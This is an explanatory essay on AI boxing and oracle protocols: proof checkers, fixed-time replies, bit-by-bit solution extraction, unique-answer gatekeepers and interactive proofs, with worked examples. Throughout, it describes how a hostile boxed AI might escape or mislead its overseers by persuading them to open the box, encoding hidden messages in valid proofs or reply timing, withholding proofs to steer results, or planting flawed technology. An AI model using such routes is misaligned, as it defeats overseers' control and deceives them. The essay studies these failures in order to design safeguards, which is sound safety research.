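# Question-and-answer protocols for a boxed AI: rounds, checkable proofs, time limits and "I do not know"

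## Boxed question-answering AIs and checkable proofs

An oracle AI is an AI system, usually imagined as far more intelligent than any human, that can act on the world only by answering questions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. Boxing is a security measure that cuts the AI off from everything except one narrow channel for questions and answers, and an AI isolated in this way is called a boxed AI. Its overseers are the people who choose the questions and act on the answers, and they do not trust it.

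Question-and-answer protocols add rules about what may pass through the channel. The strictest protocols release an answer only if a simple program can confirm a proof of it, send every reply at a fixed time, and let the AI reply that it does not know. If the box is secure and the program works, no false answer can get out, however clever or hostile the AI is.

### Why box an AI, and why a box is not enough

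*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the best-known study of the idea, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) explained why the approach still seemed worth pursuing. An AI with access to factories could break out in many physical ways, and a box removes them. Overseers can also add other controls, such as resetting the AI after each run or testing a random sample of its answers.

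His other reason is that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but they would all want a safe oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Armstrong infers that a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. He asks readers not to take that estimate too literally, with good reason. "Stay in the box" is short in English, but as he points out, a programmer would have to define what counts as the AI, including copies and slightly altered copies of its code.

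Recent papers still discuss the idea. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues as a prominent example. This system has no goals of its own. It generates theories to explain data and uses them to answer questions. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) relies on strict isolation, in which the boxed systems cannot communicate directly with each other or with humans.

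Even a perfect box lets answers through, and answers change what people do. The usual evidence that an AI's answers could persuade an overseer to open the box is a set of role-playing games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI over text chat against people who would earn $10 if they kept him in. By Armstrong's count, he persuaded three of five to let him out. Bloom and Multicore add in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that Justin Corwin ran 26 such games, and that both men won many but not all of theirs. This evidence is thin because Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him, he never published the transcripts, and a human stood in for the machine. But it does weaken the intuition that a text channel is obviously harmless, and an actual AI could offer more than a human player can. For example, it could offer a cure for all diseases, or correctly forecast a disaster and then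 claim that it could have prevented it.

Besides persuading people, an AI could hand over a brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody can detect, which Armstrong calls a "poison pill", or it could become so important to the economy that no one dares to switch it off. Even an AI that only wants to be right can do damage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that if overseers reward an AI for predictions that come true, it may pick the wording that makes its prediction come true. Yudkowsky had argued more generally early on, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that a powerful optimizer that does not share human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

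### Two earlier restrictions on answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two ways to make the answers themselves safer, both designed for the worst case. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises a numerical reward, and would get the highest possible reward by escaping. They also assume that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead to its release, so an AI free to choose any answer would pick that one.

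Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" must choose its answer from a list that the overseers believe is safe. The list may contain only "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one that the overseers think could do harm. Combining answers can make them unsafe. Suppose the overseers consider messages of up to 5 bits (32 possible messages) safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. Two AIs could each supply 5 bits, but two halves that are harmless separately may form a dangerous message together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the overseers to verify and reward each part before asking for the next, and they require an AI that cares only about the reward for its current answer.

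The "counterfactual oracle" may say as much as it likes, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Before each question, chance decides whether an "erasure event" will occur. Usually it does not. The AI then shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do the overseers read what it wrote. Occasionally the erasure does occur. No human ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the facts to come in and scores the prediction against them. If F is the quantity in question, o the AI's prediction and I a marker that equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

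R = I × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest when the AI reports its true expectation. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one. The AI does best by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody reads the report. Manipulating readers earns it nothing, since in every case with readers the reward is already fixed at zero.

In a toy experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would earn 6 without a published prediction would therefore earn 7.8 if the AI published a prediction of 6. A prediction of 10.5 would come true (4.2 + 6.3), so an AI rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would drift towards 10.5 and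 inflate the profit. The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero in the erased cases, but the design's drawback is that the error stayed above zero in the published ones. The overseers learn what would have happened without the forecast, and they can ask only about things that an automatic system can later measure.

Both designs depend on assumptions about what the AI wants. An AI that values some effect of its answer more than the reward again has a reason to manipulate its readers, and an AI that plans across several answers can assemble a dangerous message from safe pieces. Neither design lets the overseers confirm an answer when they receive it, although for some questions this is possible and requires no assumptions about the AI's motives.

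### Why checking can be easier than finding

Some of the numbers 5, 9, 14, 22, 31 and 40, each used at most once, add up to exactly 45, because 14 + 31 = 45. Anyone can check this answer with one addition, regardless of who gave it or what they hoped to gain.

Finding such a selection can be much harder than checking one. Six numbers allow 64 selections, and each additional number doubles the count. A hundred numbers allow more than 10³⁰ selections, but checking one still takes at most 99 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but no known method is fast for every list.

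The selection "14 and 31" is a certificate, a string that lets a fast program confirm a yes answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every yes has a short certificate of this kind. Here, "short" and "fast" mean that the certificate's length and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of questions that a program can answer within the same kind of time limit without a certificate. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) sets out the question of whether the two classes are the same, which remains open. Most computer scientists expect them to differ. If they were equal, there would be a fast way to find any answer that is fast to check, and a powerful AI would have less to offer on such questions, at least in principle.

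If the target is 46 instead, no selection works, and with only six numbers the AI can prove this with a short argument. If 40 is in the selection, the rest must add up to 6, which is impossible. If 31 is in and 40 is out, the rest must add up to 15, which is also impossible. If both are out, the other four numbers total 50, and no selection of them leaves out exactly 4. But the cases multiply as the list grows, and nobody knows how to keep such an argument short for every long list. Some no answers are easy to prove (if all the numbers are even, they can never reach an odd total), but the general belief is that a no to a question of this type usually has no short proof. So a boxed AI can send evidence for a yes, but it often has nothing to send that would let the overseers check a no.

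Mathematics follows the same pattern. A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact symbolic language, in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof checker is a program that tests each line against the rules and reports only whether the proof is valid, which requires no mathematical insight. Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) proposes using a hostile AI in this way. One commenter on the post writes that checking a proof of n bits takes a number of steps proportional to n, while a blind search would have to consider about 2ⁿ candidates.

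The question "Does this statement have a proof of at most n bits?" therefore has a certificate, namely the proof. If the answer is no, the statement could still be true and have only longer proofs, or none within the chosen axioms. To show that the statement is false, the AI would have to prove its negation, which would be a yes to a different question.

Computer scientists describe arrangements like these as a game between two parties. The prover, here the boxed AI, may have unlimited computing power and has to support its claims. The verifier is trusted but limited, and it decides whether to accept. They ask for two properties:

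- Completeness: if a claim is true, an honest prover can get it accepted.
- Soundness: if a claim is false, no prover can get it accepted, except with a small stated probability.

The number puzzle has both properties. If some selection of the numbers adds up to the total, an honest prover can send it, and if none does, nothing a dishonest prover sends will add up correctly. The probability of error is zero for the puzzle, but small and not zero in interactive proofs, where the verifier sends the prover random challenges over several exchanges. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops proofs of this kind for checking a single powerful AI model.

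### What a checker leaves to the AI

Soundness holds against every prover, including one that wants to do harm, but completeness holds only for a prover that cooperates. Neither property limits how the AI uses a true claim.

The puzzle with target 45 has four solutions: 14 + 31, 5 + 40, 5 + 9 + 31 and 9 + 14 + 22. The checker accepts all of them, so an AI can pass two bits of its own choosing to the reader by picking one. Two bits are harmless, but a long proof leaves room for far more, since the AI can reorder steps, rename symbols and add detours without making the proof invalid. Christiano gives the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory, that might be flawless and still contain an encoded threat. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. Christiano later wrote that his scheme as a whole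 does not work, but these observations do not depend on it.

The AI can also choose when to reply. If its answer can arrive at any second within ten minutes, its timing has 600 possible values and can carry a little over nine bits, even if the answer is only "yes". Christiano's remedy is a filter that accepts messages only during the ten minutes and always reports the result at the end. The filter sets a time limit and prevents the AI from signalling by replying early or late.

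The AI can still choose whether to answer. An abstention is either an "I do not know" or the absence of a valid proof when the time limit is reached. The AI may have searched and found nothing, or it may have withheld an answer when it had a valid proof or could have found one. The overseers cannot tell these cases apart, and the proof checker cannot help them because there is no proof to check.

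## The case for releasing only checked answers

Simple rules can take away a boxed AI's choice of how to word a proof and when to send it. The AI can then choose only whether to answer or stay silent, which conveys at most one bit per question. The case for releasing only checked answers is that overseers can think through everything an AI could do with one bit, but not everything it could do with a page of prose if it is far cleverer than its readers.

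The case depends on the soundness of the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that produced it shares their goals. They want to build powerful AIs that provably satisfy requirements set by humans, and they claim that no other path guarantees control. A question-and-answer protocol requires much less, because nobody has to prove anything about the AI itself as long as every answer that leaves the box has a proof.

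Many other safeguards rely on a person to judge what the AI has written. An overseer who finds a report convincing cannot be sure whether the facts or the writing convinced her, and the better the AI writes, the weaker her conviction is as evidence that the report is true. Persuasive writing has no effect on a proof checker. A more intelligent AI can find more proofs, perhaps including some that no human would have found, but it cannot make an unprovable statement provable. It can therefore give the overseers more answers but is no more able to mislead them with a false one, although it may get better at choosing when to stay silent.

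Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher, worked out an early version of the idea in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which he posted on LessWrong on 20 December 2010. He hoped that overseers with a secure box could make an AI "extraordinarily good at solving problems but completely incapable of doing any damage". They would probably not have to do this for long, because the AI's solutions would help them reach a more stable situation. His companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, describes the most ambitious request, a friendly AI whose friendliness a program can verify. Christiano wrote that he did not think boxing was a good idea, but that people may have little control over when a dangerous AI becomes possible, and that thinking rigorously about a hostile AI is good practice for designing a safe one.

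### One round, step by step

In its simplest form, the protocol runs as follows.

1. The overseers write a statement S in a formal language. They also fix the axioms, a maximum proof length and a time limit.
2. The AI submits a proof of S, a disproof of S (a proof of "not S"), or nothing.
3. The proof checker tests the submission. If the proof is invalid or too long, the checker treats it as if the AI had sent nothing.
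4. When the time limit expires, and never earlier, the channel reports "proved", "disproved" or "I do not know".
5. The system deletes the submission, and no human ever reads it.

In the earlier number puzzle, S would be "some of the numbers 5, 9, 14, 22, 31 and 40 add up to exactly 45". The AI can submit any of the four selections that work, and the overseers will see the same word, "proved", at the same moment. Step 5 deletes the proof, along with any message the AI has hidden in it.

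The channel has three possible messages, but the AI can choose between at most two of them, so it controls at most one bit. In a consistent system, no statement has both a proof and a disproof. If S has a proof, the AI can bring about only "proved" or "I do not know". If S has a disproof, it can bring about only "disproved" or "I do not know". If S has neither within the length limit, the report will be "I do not know" whatever the AI does. A commenter on Christiano's post wondered whether AIs that could not find solutions might go on strike. Christiano replied that an AI in this position "has literally no agency".

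If the axioms are true, the AI can therefore choose only between giving the true answer and giving no answer. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. Suppose someone adds to the standard axioms of arithmetic another axiom saying that the standard ones lead to a contradiction. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, the enlarged system is consistent if ordinary arithmetic is, yet it proves a false statement, its own extra axiom. An AI working in that system still could not choose between "proved" and "disproved", but some of the statements it proved would be false.

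This matters less in practice than it might seem. For a statement that a finite computation could settle, such as the number puzzle, the proof system only needs to be consistent. Any reasonable system can prove the correct result of the computation, so it would contradict itself if it also proved a wrong one. For other statements, the overseers need axioms they believe, which they choose before the AI sends anything. Mathematicians have worked with the usual axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

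The length limit also bounds the checker's task, and it turns a vague request ("prove this if you can") into a definite question about proofs of at most n bits.

### From one bit to a whole solution

The reply "proved" is useful to a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture holds, but much less useful to an engineer who asks whether any bridge design meets a list of conditions, because she wants the design. Christiano raised this difficulty himself, asking what good it is just to know that a solution exists.

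Christiano was interested in constraint satisfaction problems, where someone looks for a message that meets many conditions and a program can check each one. The message might be a proof of a given theorem, or a physical theory that accounts for a large body of experimental results that nobody can yet explain. His solution is to ask the AI many yes-or-no questions and put the message together from the replies, rather than let the AI pick the message that suits it best.

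*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* presents the scheme as a story about a genie that is cleverer than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy civilisation. The genie is in a bottle and can speak only through a filter. Its owner cannot expect help from it, since a hostile genie that suspects a trick can always stay silent. Christiano therefore gives her leverage. She can destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect this one, and the genie cares about which she chooses more than about anything else. She can also conjure as many new genies as she likes.

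For an AI, the filter is a proof checker, and reward and punishment replace release and destruction. After each ten-minute round, the filter reports "yes" if it received a valid solution and "no" otherwise. The overseers reward the AI for a "yes" and punish it for a "no". They destroy the AI in either case and start a new one for the next question. Unlike the three-way protocol, this one has no "disproved" answer, so a "no" may mean either that no solution exists or that the AI abstained.

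To extract a proof of some theorem, the overseers first find the proof's length. They ask one AI for a proof of length 1, the next for a proof of length 2, and so on until an AI succeeds, say at 10,000,000 bits. Then they work out the proof bit by bit, starting by asking whether there is a proof of this length that begins with 0. If the report is yes, they ask about 00, and if it is no, they ask about 1. Each round adds a bit or rules one out. They end up with the shortest proof that the AIs could find and, among proofs of that length, the one that comes first in alphabetical order (with 0 before 1).

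A formula with three variables is enough to show the second stage. Each variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and the AI has to make the whole of this formula true:

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3)

If the variables are switches, at least one of switches 1 and 2 must be on, switch 3 must be on if switch 1 is, and switches 2 and 3 must not both be on. Of the eight possible settings, only 010 and 101 satisfy all three conditions. The overseers know that the solution has three bits, so they do not need to search for its length.

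| Question to a new AI | Solutions that would pass the filter | Report | What the overseers conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution that begins with 0? | 010 | yes | The first bit can be 0 |
| Is there a solution that begins with 00? | none | no | The second bit should be 1 |
| Is there a solution that begins with 010? | 010 | yes | 010 is a solution |

The last question matters, even though the overseers could have guessed 010 or 011 by then, because a yes to a complete string means the checker has accepted exactly that string. A misleading "no" earlier can make the search end at a different solution or at none, but not at a false one.

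If the AIs answer whenever they can, none of them can affect the result. An AI that preferred 101 could not send it in reply to the first question, and the AI that received the second question could do nothing. Christiano made the strong claim that the genie has "exactly zero influence" over which solution comes out.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, questioned the need for this machinery. If the rewards already make the AI honest, he argued, the overseers could just ask for the shortest answer in plain English. Christiano replied that his own questions create the right incentive because the filter can check whether the AI has complied, and a request in plain English has no such filter. A commenter with the username jimrandomh gave a better answer in the same discussion. The checker already keeps out incorrect solutions, he wrote, and the danger is a correct solution that the AI has optimised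 against the reader in every other respect. The search is meant to leave the AI no control over the answer beyond whether it is correct.

A solution can do harm even if the AI did not choose it. Christiano gives the example that if almost all cures for cancer also happened to wipe out humanity, a cure chosen without malice would probably do so too. The search protects the overseers against the AI's choice among solutions, but not against leaving something they care about out of the conditions a solution must meet.

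### Two trillion questions, or about eighty

The simple version is slow because it takes about two questions per bit of the proof, one to find the length and one to spell out the contents. A proof of 10,000,000 bits would need about 20 million rounds, which would take roughly 380 years at ten minutes each. By jimrandomh's estimate, running the AI that many times might be out of reach, but present-day computers can easily handle the checker's total work, which grows with the square of the proof's length.

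The overseers can find the length of the shortest proof faster with a binary search than by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. They first ask whether there is a proof of at most half a trillion bits. Depending on the report, they then ask about a quarter or three quarters of a trillion, and they keep halving the range. Since 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than a trillion, about 40 questions find the exact length among a trillion possibilities.

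The contents are harder to determine, as jimrandomh pointed out. Forty yes-or-no replies can distinguish at most 2⁴⁰ possibilities, and there may be vastly more proofs than that, so a short series of replies cannot identify the alphabetically first proof. Christiano agreed and explained that his shortcut instead picks out a proof at random and lets the AI send all of it in the last round.

To make this safe, the overseers must first arrange that only one proof can get through. They do so by adding random constraints. A constraint could work as follows: toss a coin for each position in the proof to decide whether that position counts, then toss one more coin to decide whether the number of 1s in the counted positions must be even or odd. Any particular proof has a probability of one half of meeting such a constraint. If there are N proofs to begin with, an average of N/2 meet one constraint,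 N/4 meet two, and

N / 2ᵏ

meet k of them. When k is close to the base-2 logarithm of N, about one proof is left.

For the three-bit formula, there are eight ways to choose which positions count and two choices of even or odd, so there are 16 equally likely constraints. If the overseers require an odd number of 1s among all three positions, the constraint keeps 010, which has one, and removes 101, which has two. But if they count only the first two positions, each solution has one 1 there, so the constraint keeps both or removes both. Of the 16 constraints, 4 leave both solutions, 4 leave none and 8 leave exactly one, so a single constraint isolates a solution half the time.

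The overseers can find the right number of constraints without knowing N. There are at most 2ⁿ possible proofs of n bits, so the number lies between 0 and n, and a second binary search finds it. For a proof of a trillion bits, the overseers first ask whether any proof meets the first half-trillion constraints on their list. They keep halving the range until they reach the largest number of constraints that some proof satisfies. This takes about 40 more questions. Together with the search for the length, that makes about 80 questions, the figure Christiano gives for a proof of this length.

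One more round releases the proof. At ten minutes per round, the whole procedure takes about thirteen and a half hours, while the simple version would need about two trillion rounds, or 38 million years. Christiano called the faster version "a little slow but not unreasonable" and noted that the overseers could safely run a few of the questions in parallel.

The idea of isolating a solution, which Christiano credited from memory to "probably Vazirani", comes from a theorem by the computer scientists Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. They used random constraints to show that puzzles with a single solution are not much easier than puzzles in general. A fast method for puzzles known to have at most one solution would give a fast randomized method for every problem in NP. Christiano only sketches his version, which leaves one or two proofs at the end of the second search, but he says that a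 careful version can make the chance of error negligible.

The shortcut also has a weakness that the slow method lacks, because a single wrong silence can undo the protection that the other 80 or so rounds were meant to provide. In the slow method, an AI that wrongly stays silent sends the search down a different branch, which influences one bit. In the shortcut, the overseers rely on the second search to tell them when only one proof is left. Suppose they need 1,000 constraints to isolate a single proof, but the AI that they ask about 900 constraints stays silent although it has a proof. The search will then settle just below 900, where roughly 2¹⁰⁰ proofs still meet the constraints. The AI in the last round can send any one of them, which gives it about 100 bits to use as it likes.

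### What the AI has to want

In Christiano's scheme, the overseers can trust a "yes" without assuming anything about the AI, because the filter returns "yes" only when it has a valid solution. But a "no" may mean that the AI found a solution and withheld it. In the three-bit example, suppose the AI that receives the first question finds 010 but does not submit it. The filter returns "no", so the overseers turn to solutions that begin with 1 and end up with 101, a correct solution that the AI has chosen for them.

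Christiano's argument that the AI will not withhold a proof depends on the AI's motives. His post assumes that the AI maximises a utility function (a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome) and that punishment would lower its utility by more than the later effects of its silence could ever raise it. The AI can be dishonest only by withholding a proof, and the overseers punish every AI that does not supply one, so under these assumptions an AI that has a proof will always submit it.

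jimrandomh restated the assumption in a more exact form. Each AI has what economists call lexicographic preferences, which work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The AI first compares outcomes by whether it escapes punishment. Only between outcomes that are equal in this respect does it prefer the one in which the world ends. No amount of destruction can then make up for being punished, so even an AI that hates humanity has no reason to make a sacrifice for the sake of harming it. He added a condition that the original post had left out, namely that the overseers commit themselves to finishing the procedure whatever they predict the AIs will do.

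These rules punish some AIs for failing at impossible tasks. If the shortest proof has 10,000,000 bits, the overseers will first ask 9,999,999 AIs for shorter proofs that do not exist, and punish all of them. One commenter worried that this would make AIs resist, and that the overseers would need a second, harsher punishment for those that refused to cooperate. But the threat only has to work on AIs that have a proof to withhold, and an AI with an impossible task has none.

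Christiano thought that building an AI with the right preferences would be much easier than building a friendly one. His model is an AI that tries to get the world to press its reward button before its punishment button. The order matters because an AI that cared about the total number of presses might accept a punishment now in the hope that a later AI, which it had helped to escape, would repay it with many presses of its reward button. Similarly, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could gain a great deal from a conquered world, while one that only wants the first paperclip to exist as soon as possible gains nothing from waiting. Christiano also considered destroying all information about what the AI wanted so that no future AI could repay it, but the only methods he could think of involved a quantum computer, and he judged them impractical unless advanced AI was very far off.

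The overseers' side of the bargain is easier to keep. They must commit in advance to pressing one button after a yes and the other after a no. Since the AI can cause only these two results, they can examine both beforehand and check that they will be willing to follow through.

This is a modest requirement compared with giving an AI human values, but it is still a requirement on what the AI wants, and checked proofs were attractive largely because they did not need one. Even jimrandomh, who defended the reasoning, thought the assumption very unlikely to hold in reality. An AI that took over the universe might find a way to undo its punishment that no human had foreseen, and it would then prefer the takeover. Christiano's argument, which he later withdrew, was meant to show that a particular kind of AI would hand over an unbiased solution. It does not show how the overseers could tell whether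 the boxed AI was of that kind.

The one-round protocol does not share this problem, because its guarantee covers only the answers it releases. If the report is "proved" or "disproved", the AI's motives are irrelevant. The problem arises when the overseers treat a missing proof as evidence that no proof exists, as they do at every "no" in Christiano's searches.

### Letting only a unique answer through

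A 2015 variation, credited to Zvi Schreiber, releases a whole answer from the box in a single round and uses no rewards. A program called the gatekeeper sits between the AI and its overseers and passes an answer only if it is the only possible correct answer.

The overseers send the gatekeeper a question and a formal proof that the question has at most one valid answer. The gatekeeper checks this proof before the AI learns anything. If the proof is sound, the gatekeeper gives the AI the question and checks whether any reply is valid. After exactly one hour, the gatekeeper sends the overseers either the valid answer or a notice that it has none. The fixed hour has the same purpose as Christiano's ten minutes.

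Computer scientists call the class of suitable questions UP, the part of NP in which every yes has exactly one certificate. Suppose the overseers ask for the prime factors of 8,633 in ascending order. The answer is 89 and 97, and a program can confirm it by multiplying the two and testing that each is prime. Mathematicians have proved that every whole number above 1 has only one such list, so the overseers can rely on the same proof for a number with a thousand digits. Finding the factors of such a number might take a very powerful AI, but the AI would have no freedom in how to report them.

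The gatekeeper therefore removes the AI's choice of answer by proof, whereas Christiano used incentives. An AI that wants to do harm can send 89 and 97 or nothing. Another AI's earlier silence cannot give it more options, because the overseers established that the answer was unique without asking any AI. But someone has to establish this for every kind of question, and most interesting questions do not have a unique answer. The three-bit formula has two solutions and the number puzzle with target 45 has four, so the gatekeeper would reject both. A theorem usually has infinitely many proofs, since anyone can add superfluous steps.

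Random constraints make it likely that only one solution is left, but the gatekeeper needs proof that there is only one. The overseers could instead ask for the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, which is unique by definition. But then the gatekeeper would have to confirm that there is no shorter proof and no alphabetically earlier one of the same length. Such a claim generally has no short certificate, so even a fully cooperative AI that had found the right proof would have no quick way to convince the gatekeeper with a single finished proof.

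## The case for questioning in rounds with interactive proofs

A boxed AI often cannot prove that the answer to a question is no, which is a problem for both the gatekeeper and Christiano's searches. Interactive proofs solve this problem by having the prover answer random challenges instead of submitting one finished proof.

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, gives a textbook example. A verifier who cannot tell red from green holds two wallets, and the prover claims that their colours differ. She puts the wallets behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks which is the red one. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers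 therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

The coin is essential because if she swapped the wallets in a pattern that the prover knew, he could pass the test with two identical wallets. More generally, a prover that can predict every challenge could write down the whole conversation in advance and submit it as an ordinary certificate, so a verifier that uses no randomness can confirm only yes answers to problems in NP.

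### A proof that a formula has no solution

Consider the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1) and (not x2)

If we think of the two variables as switches, at least one must be on and both must be off, so none of the four settings works. With 100 variables, there would be too many settings to try. The sum-check protocol lets a prover show that every setting fails while the verifier does only a modest amount of arithmetic.

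The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The result is

g(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x1)(1 − x2)

When x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, g equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum of g over all four settings is the number of solutions. The prover claims that this sum is 0.

A switch has no position 5, but the polynomial has a value there, and the verifier uses such values to catch lies. Both parties calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so −20 is the same as 81. Suppose the verifier's two random challenges are 5 and 7.

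1. The prover leaves x1 open, writes X for it, and adds up g over the two values of x2. Since g(X, 1) is always 0, the message is X(1 − X).
2. The verifier checks that the message's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 0 + 0 = 0. It then sends the challenge 5 and works out the message's value there, 5 × (1 − 5) = −20, or 81. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 81.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y), which is −20 + 36Y − 16Y².
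4. The verifier checks the values at 0 and 1 again. They are −20 and 0, which add up to 81 as required. It picks the challenge 7 and gets −20 + 252 − 784 = −552, or 54.
5. No variables are left, so the verifier puts 5 and 7 into g itself. It gets (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 5)(1 − 7) = (−23)(−4)(−6) = −552, which is again 54, and accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the formula has one solution. The true first message would fail the check, so the prover has to send something else, such as X(1 − X) + X, which passes because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. At the challenge 5, however, the false message gives −15, which is 86 modulo 101, while the true value is 81. The prover now has to support this second false claim with another false message, perhaps the true second message plus 5Y. This also passes, because 81 + 5 = 86. But at the challenge 7 the false message gives 54 + 35 = 89. The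 verifier then evaluates g directly, gets 54 and rejects.

A lie survives only if a challenge happens to fall where the false polynomial and the true one agree. The messages here have degree at most 2 (the verifier rejects anything higher), and two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two of the 101 possible challenges. The prover therefore escapes with a probability of at most 2/101 in each round and at most 4/101, about 4%, overall. For n variables, degree d in each variable and a prime modulus p, the bound is

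error ≤ nd / p

The overseers can make the error as small as they like by using a larger modulus. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 101, the bound for this formula falls below 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the verifier's only extra work is handling longer numbers.

The modulus p must also be larger than the number of settings, or a formula with exactly p solutions would appear to have none. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions joined by "and", a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰ is enough. The degree in each variable is then at most 400, and the error is at most 40,000 / 2¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. The verifier reads 100 messages of at most 401 numbers each and evaluates the polynomial once.

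### The NP-Oracle and the IP-Oracle

A 2022 proposal applies interactive proofs to a boxed AI. Its "NP-Oracle" is essentially the one-round protocol. In its "IP-Oracle", the AI is the prover, a program is the verifier, and only the program's verdict leaves the box. The AI sends the verifier far more than one bit, but the polynomials and challenges stay inside the box, so the AI gains no way to phrase a message to its overseers.

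As in the one-round protocol, the overseers read "I do not know" unless the AI proves a yes or a no. Apart from the small error, the AI cannot choose between yes and no.

In Christiano's bit-by-bit search, an AI could steer the overseers from the solution 010 to 101 by staying silent. An IP-Oracle prevents this because it returns "no" only after the AI has proved that answer, for example by running the sum-check protocol on the formula with the first bits filled in. The AI can still stop the search by staying silent, which produces "I do not know". The overseers therefore reach either the alphabetically first solution or none, without needing rewards or punishments to rule out the others.

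The errors add up over a long search but remain negligible. Even 20 million questions with an error of 3 × 10⁻²⁶ each would give a total error below 10⁻¹⁸.

Interactive proofs reach much further than formulas without solutions. IP is the class of questions that a fast verifier can settle by questioning a prover in this way. PSPACE is the class that a program can settle with a limited amount of memory, however long it runs, where the limit is some fixed power of the question's size. A theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992 states that the two classes are the same:

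IP = PSPACE

Counting the solutions of a formula is in PSPACE, because a program can try one setting at a time and reuse the same memory. PSPACE also includes playing many board games perfectly on boards of any size, and finding the alphabetically first of the shortest certificates. The proof of the theorem extends the sum-check idea to statements that alternate between "for every" and "there is", and adds steps that keep the polynomials' degrees low.

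### What the honest prover has to compute

Shamir's theorem guarantees that the verifier's work is small, but the honest prover's work may be enormous. The obvious way to compute the first sum-check message for a formula with 100 variables is to add up 2⁹⁹ values at each of several points. At 10¹⁸ additions per second, each point would take about 20,000 years. Some formulas allow shortcuts, but no known method is fast for all formulas.

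An honest AI could be sure that a formula has no solution and still be unable to prove it in this way. A well-designed search can often establish that there is no solution without trying every setting, but the verifier will ask for sums at points such as x1 = 5, which such a search never computes. The 2022 proposal left open how much extra work the prover would have to do. According to the proposal, if that work proved too hard even for an advanced AI, the method might be useless, or might merely slow down a team that was trying to be careful.

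Doubly efficient interactive proofs limit the work on both sides. The honest prover's time may grow only as a fixed power of the time that the computation itself takes, and the verifier's time is close to proportional to the length of the input. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* builds on a protocol of this kind by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Its costs depend on the computation's size S, which is the total number of elementary steps, and on its depth D, which is the longest chain of steps that each need an earlier result. For an input of length n, the verifier's time is roughly

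n + D × (a power of log S)

The verifier starts with the claim about the output and uses sum-check to reduce it to a claim about the layer of steps just before. It repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the input, which it can inspect itself. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers (say, a thousand) and only slightly with the total number of steps (say, a trillion).

A doubly efficient proof shows that a particular program produces a particular output. The overseers must have the program, and the AI must be able to run it. If their only program for a puzzle tries every setting, the AI must try every setting to prove that there is no solution. Doubly efficient proofs therefore suit calculations that are too long for the overseers but feasible for the AI, a much smaller class than PSPACE.

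### When the computation consults people or the web

Some useful computations contain steps that nobody can write as a formula. Suppose an AI drafts a long legal contract, and a program decides whether to approve it by asking lawyers about each passage. Computer scientists call the lawyers an "oracle", a source that answers questions but whose inner workings are hidden. A database or the web could also be an oracle. This use of the term is unrelated to oracle AIs.

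Sum-check fails here at its last step. In the example, the verifier could evaluate the polynomial at x1 = 5 and x2 = 7 because it had the formula. A lawyer can decide whether a passage of ordinary letters, stored as 0s and 1s, is acceptable, but she can't decide this for a passage in which some of the bits are 5 and 7.

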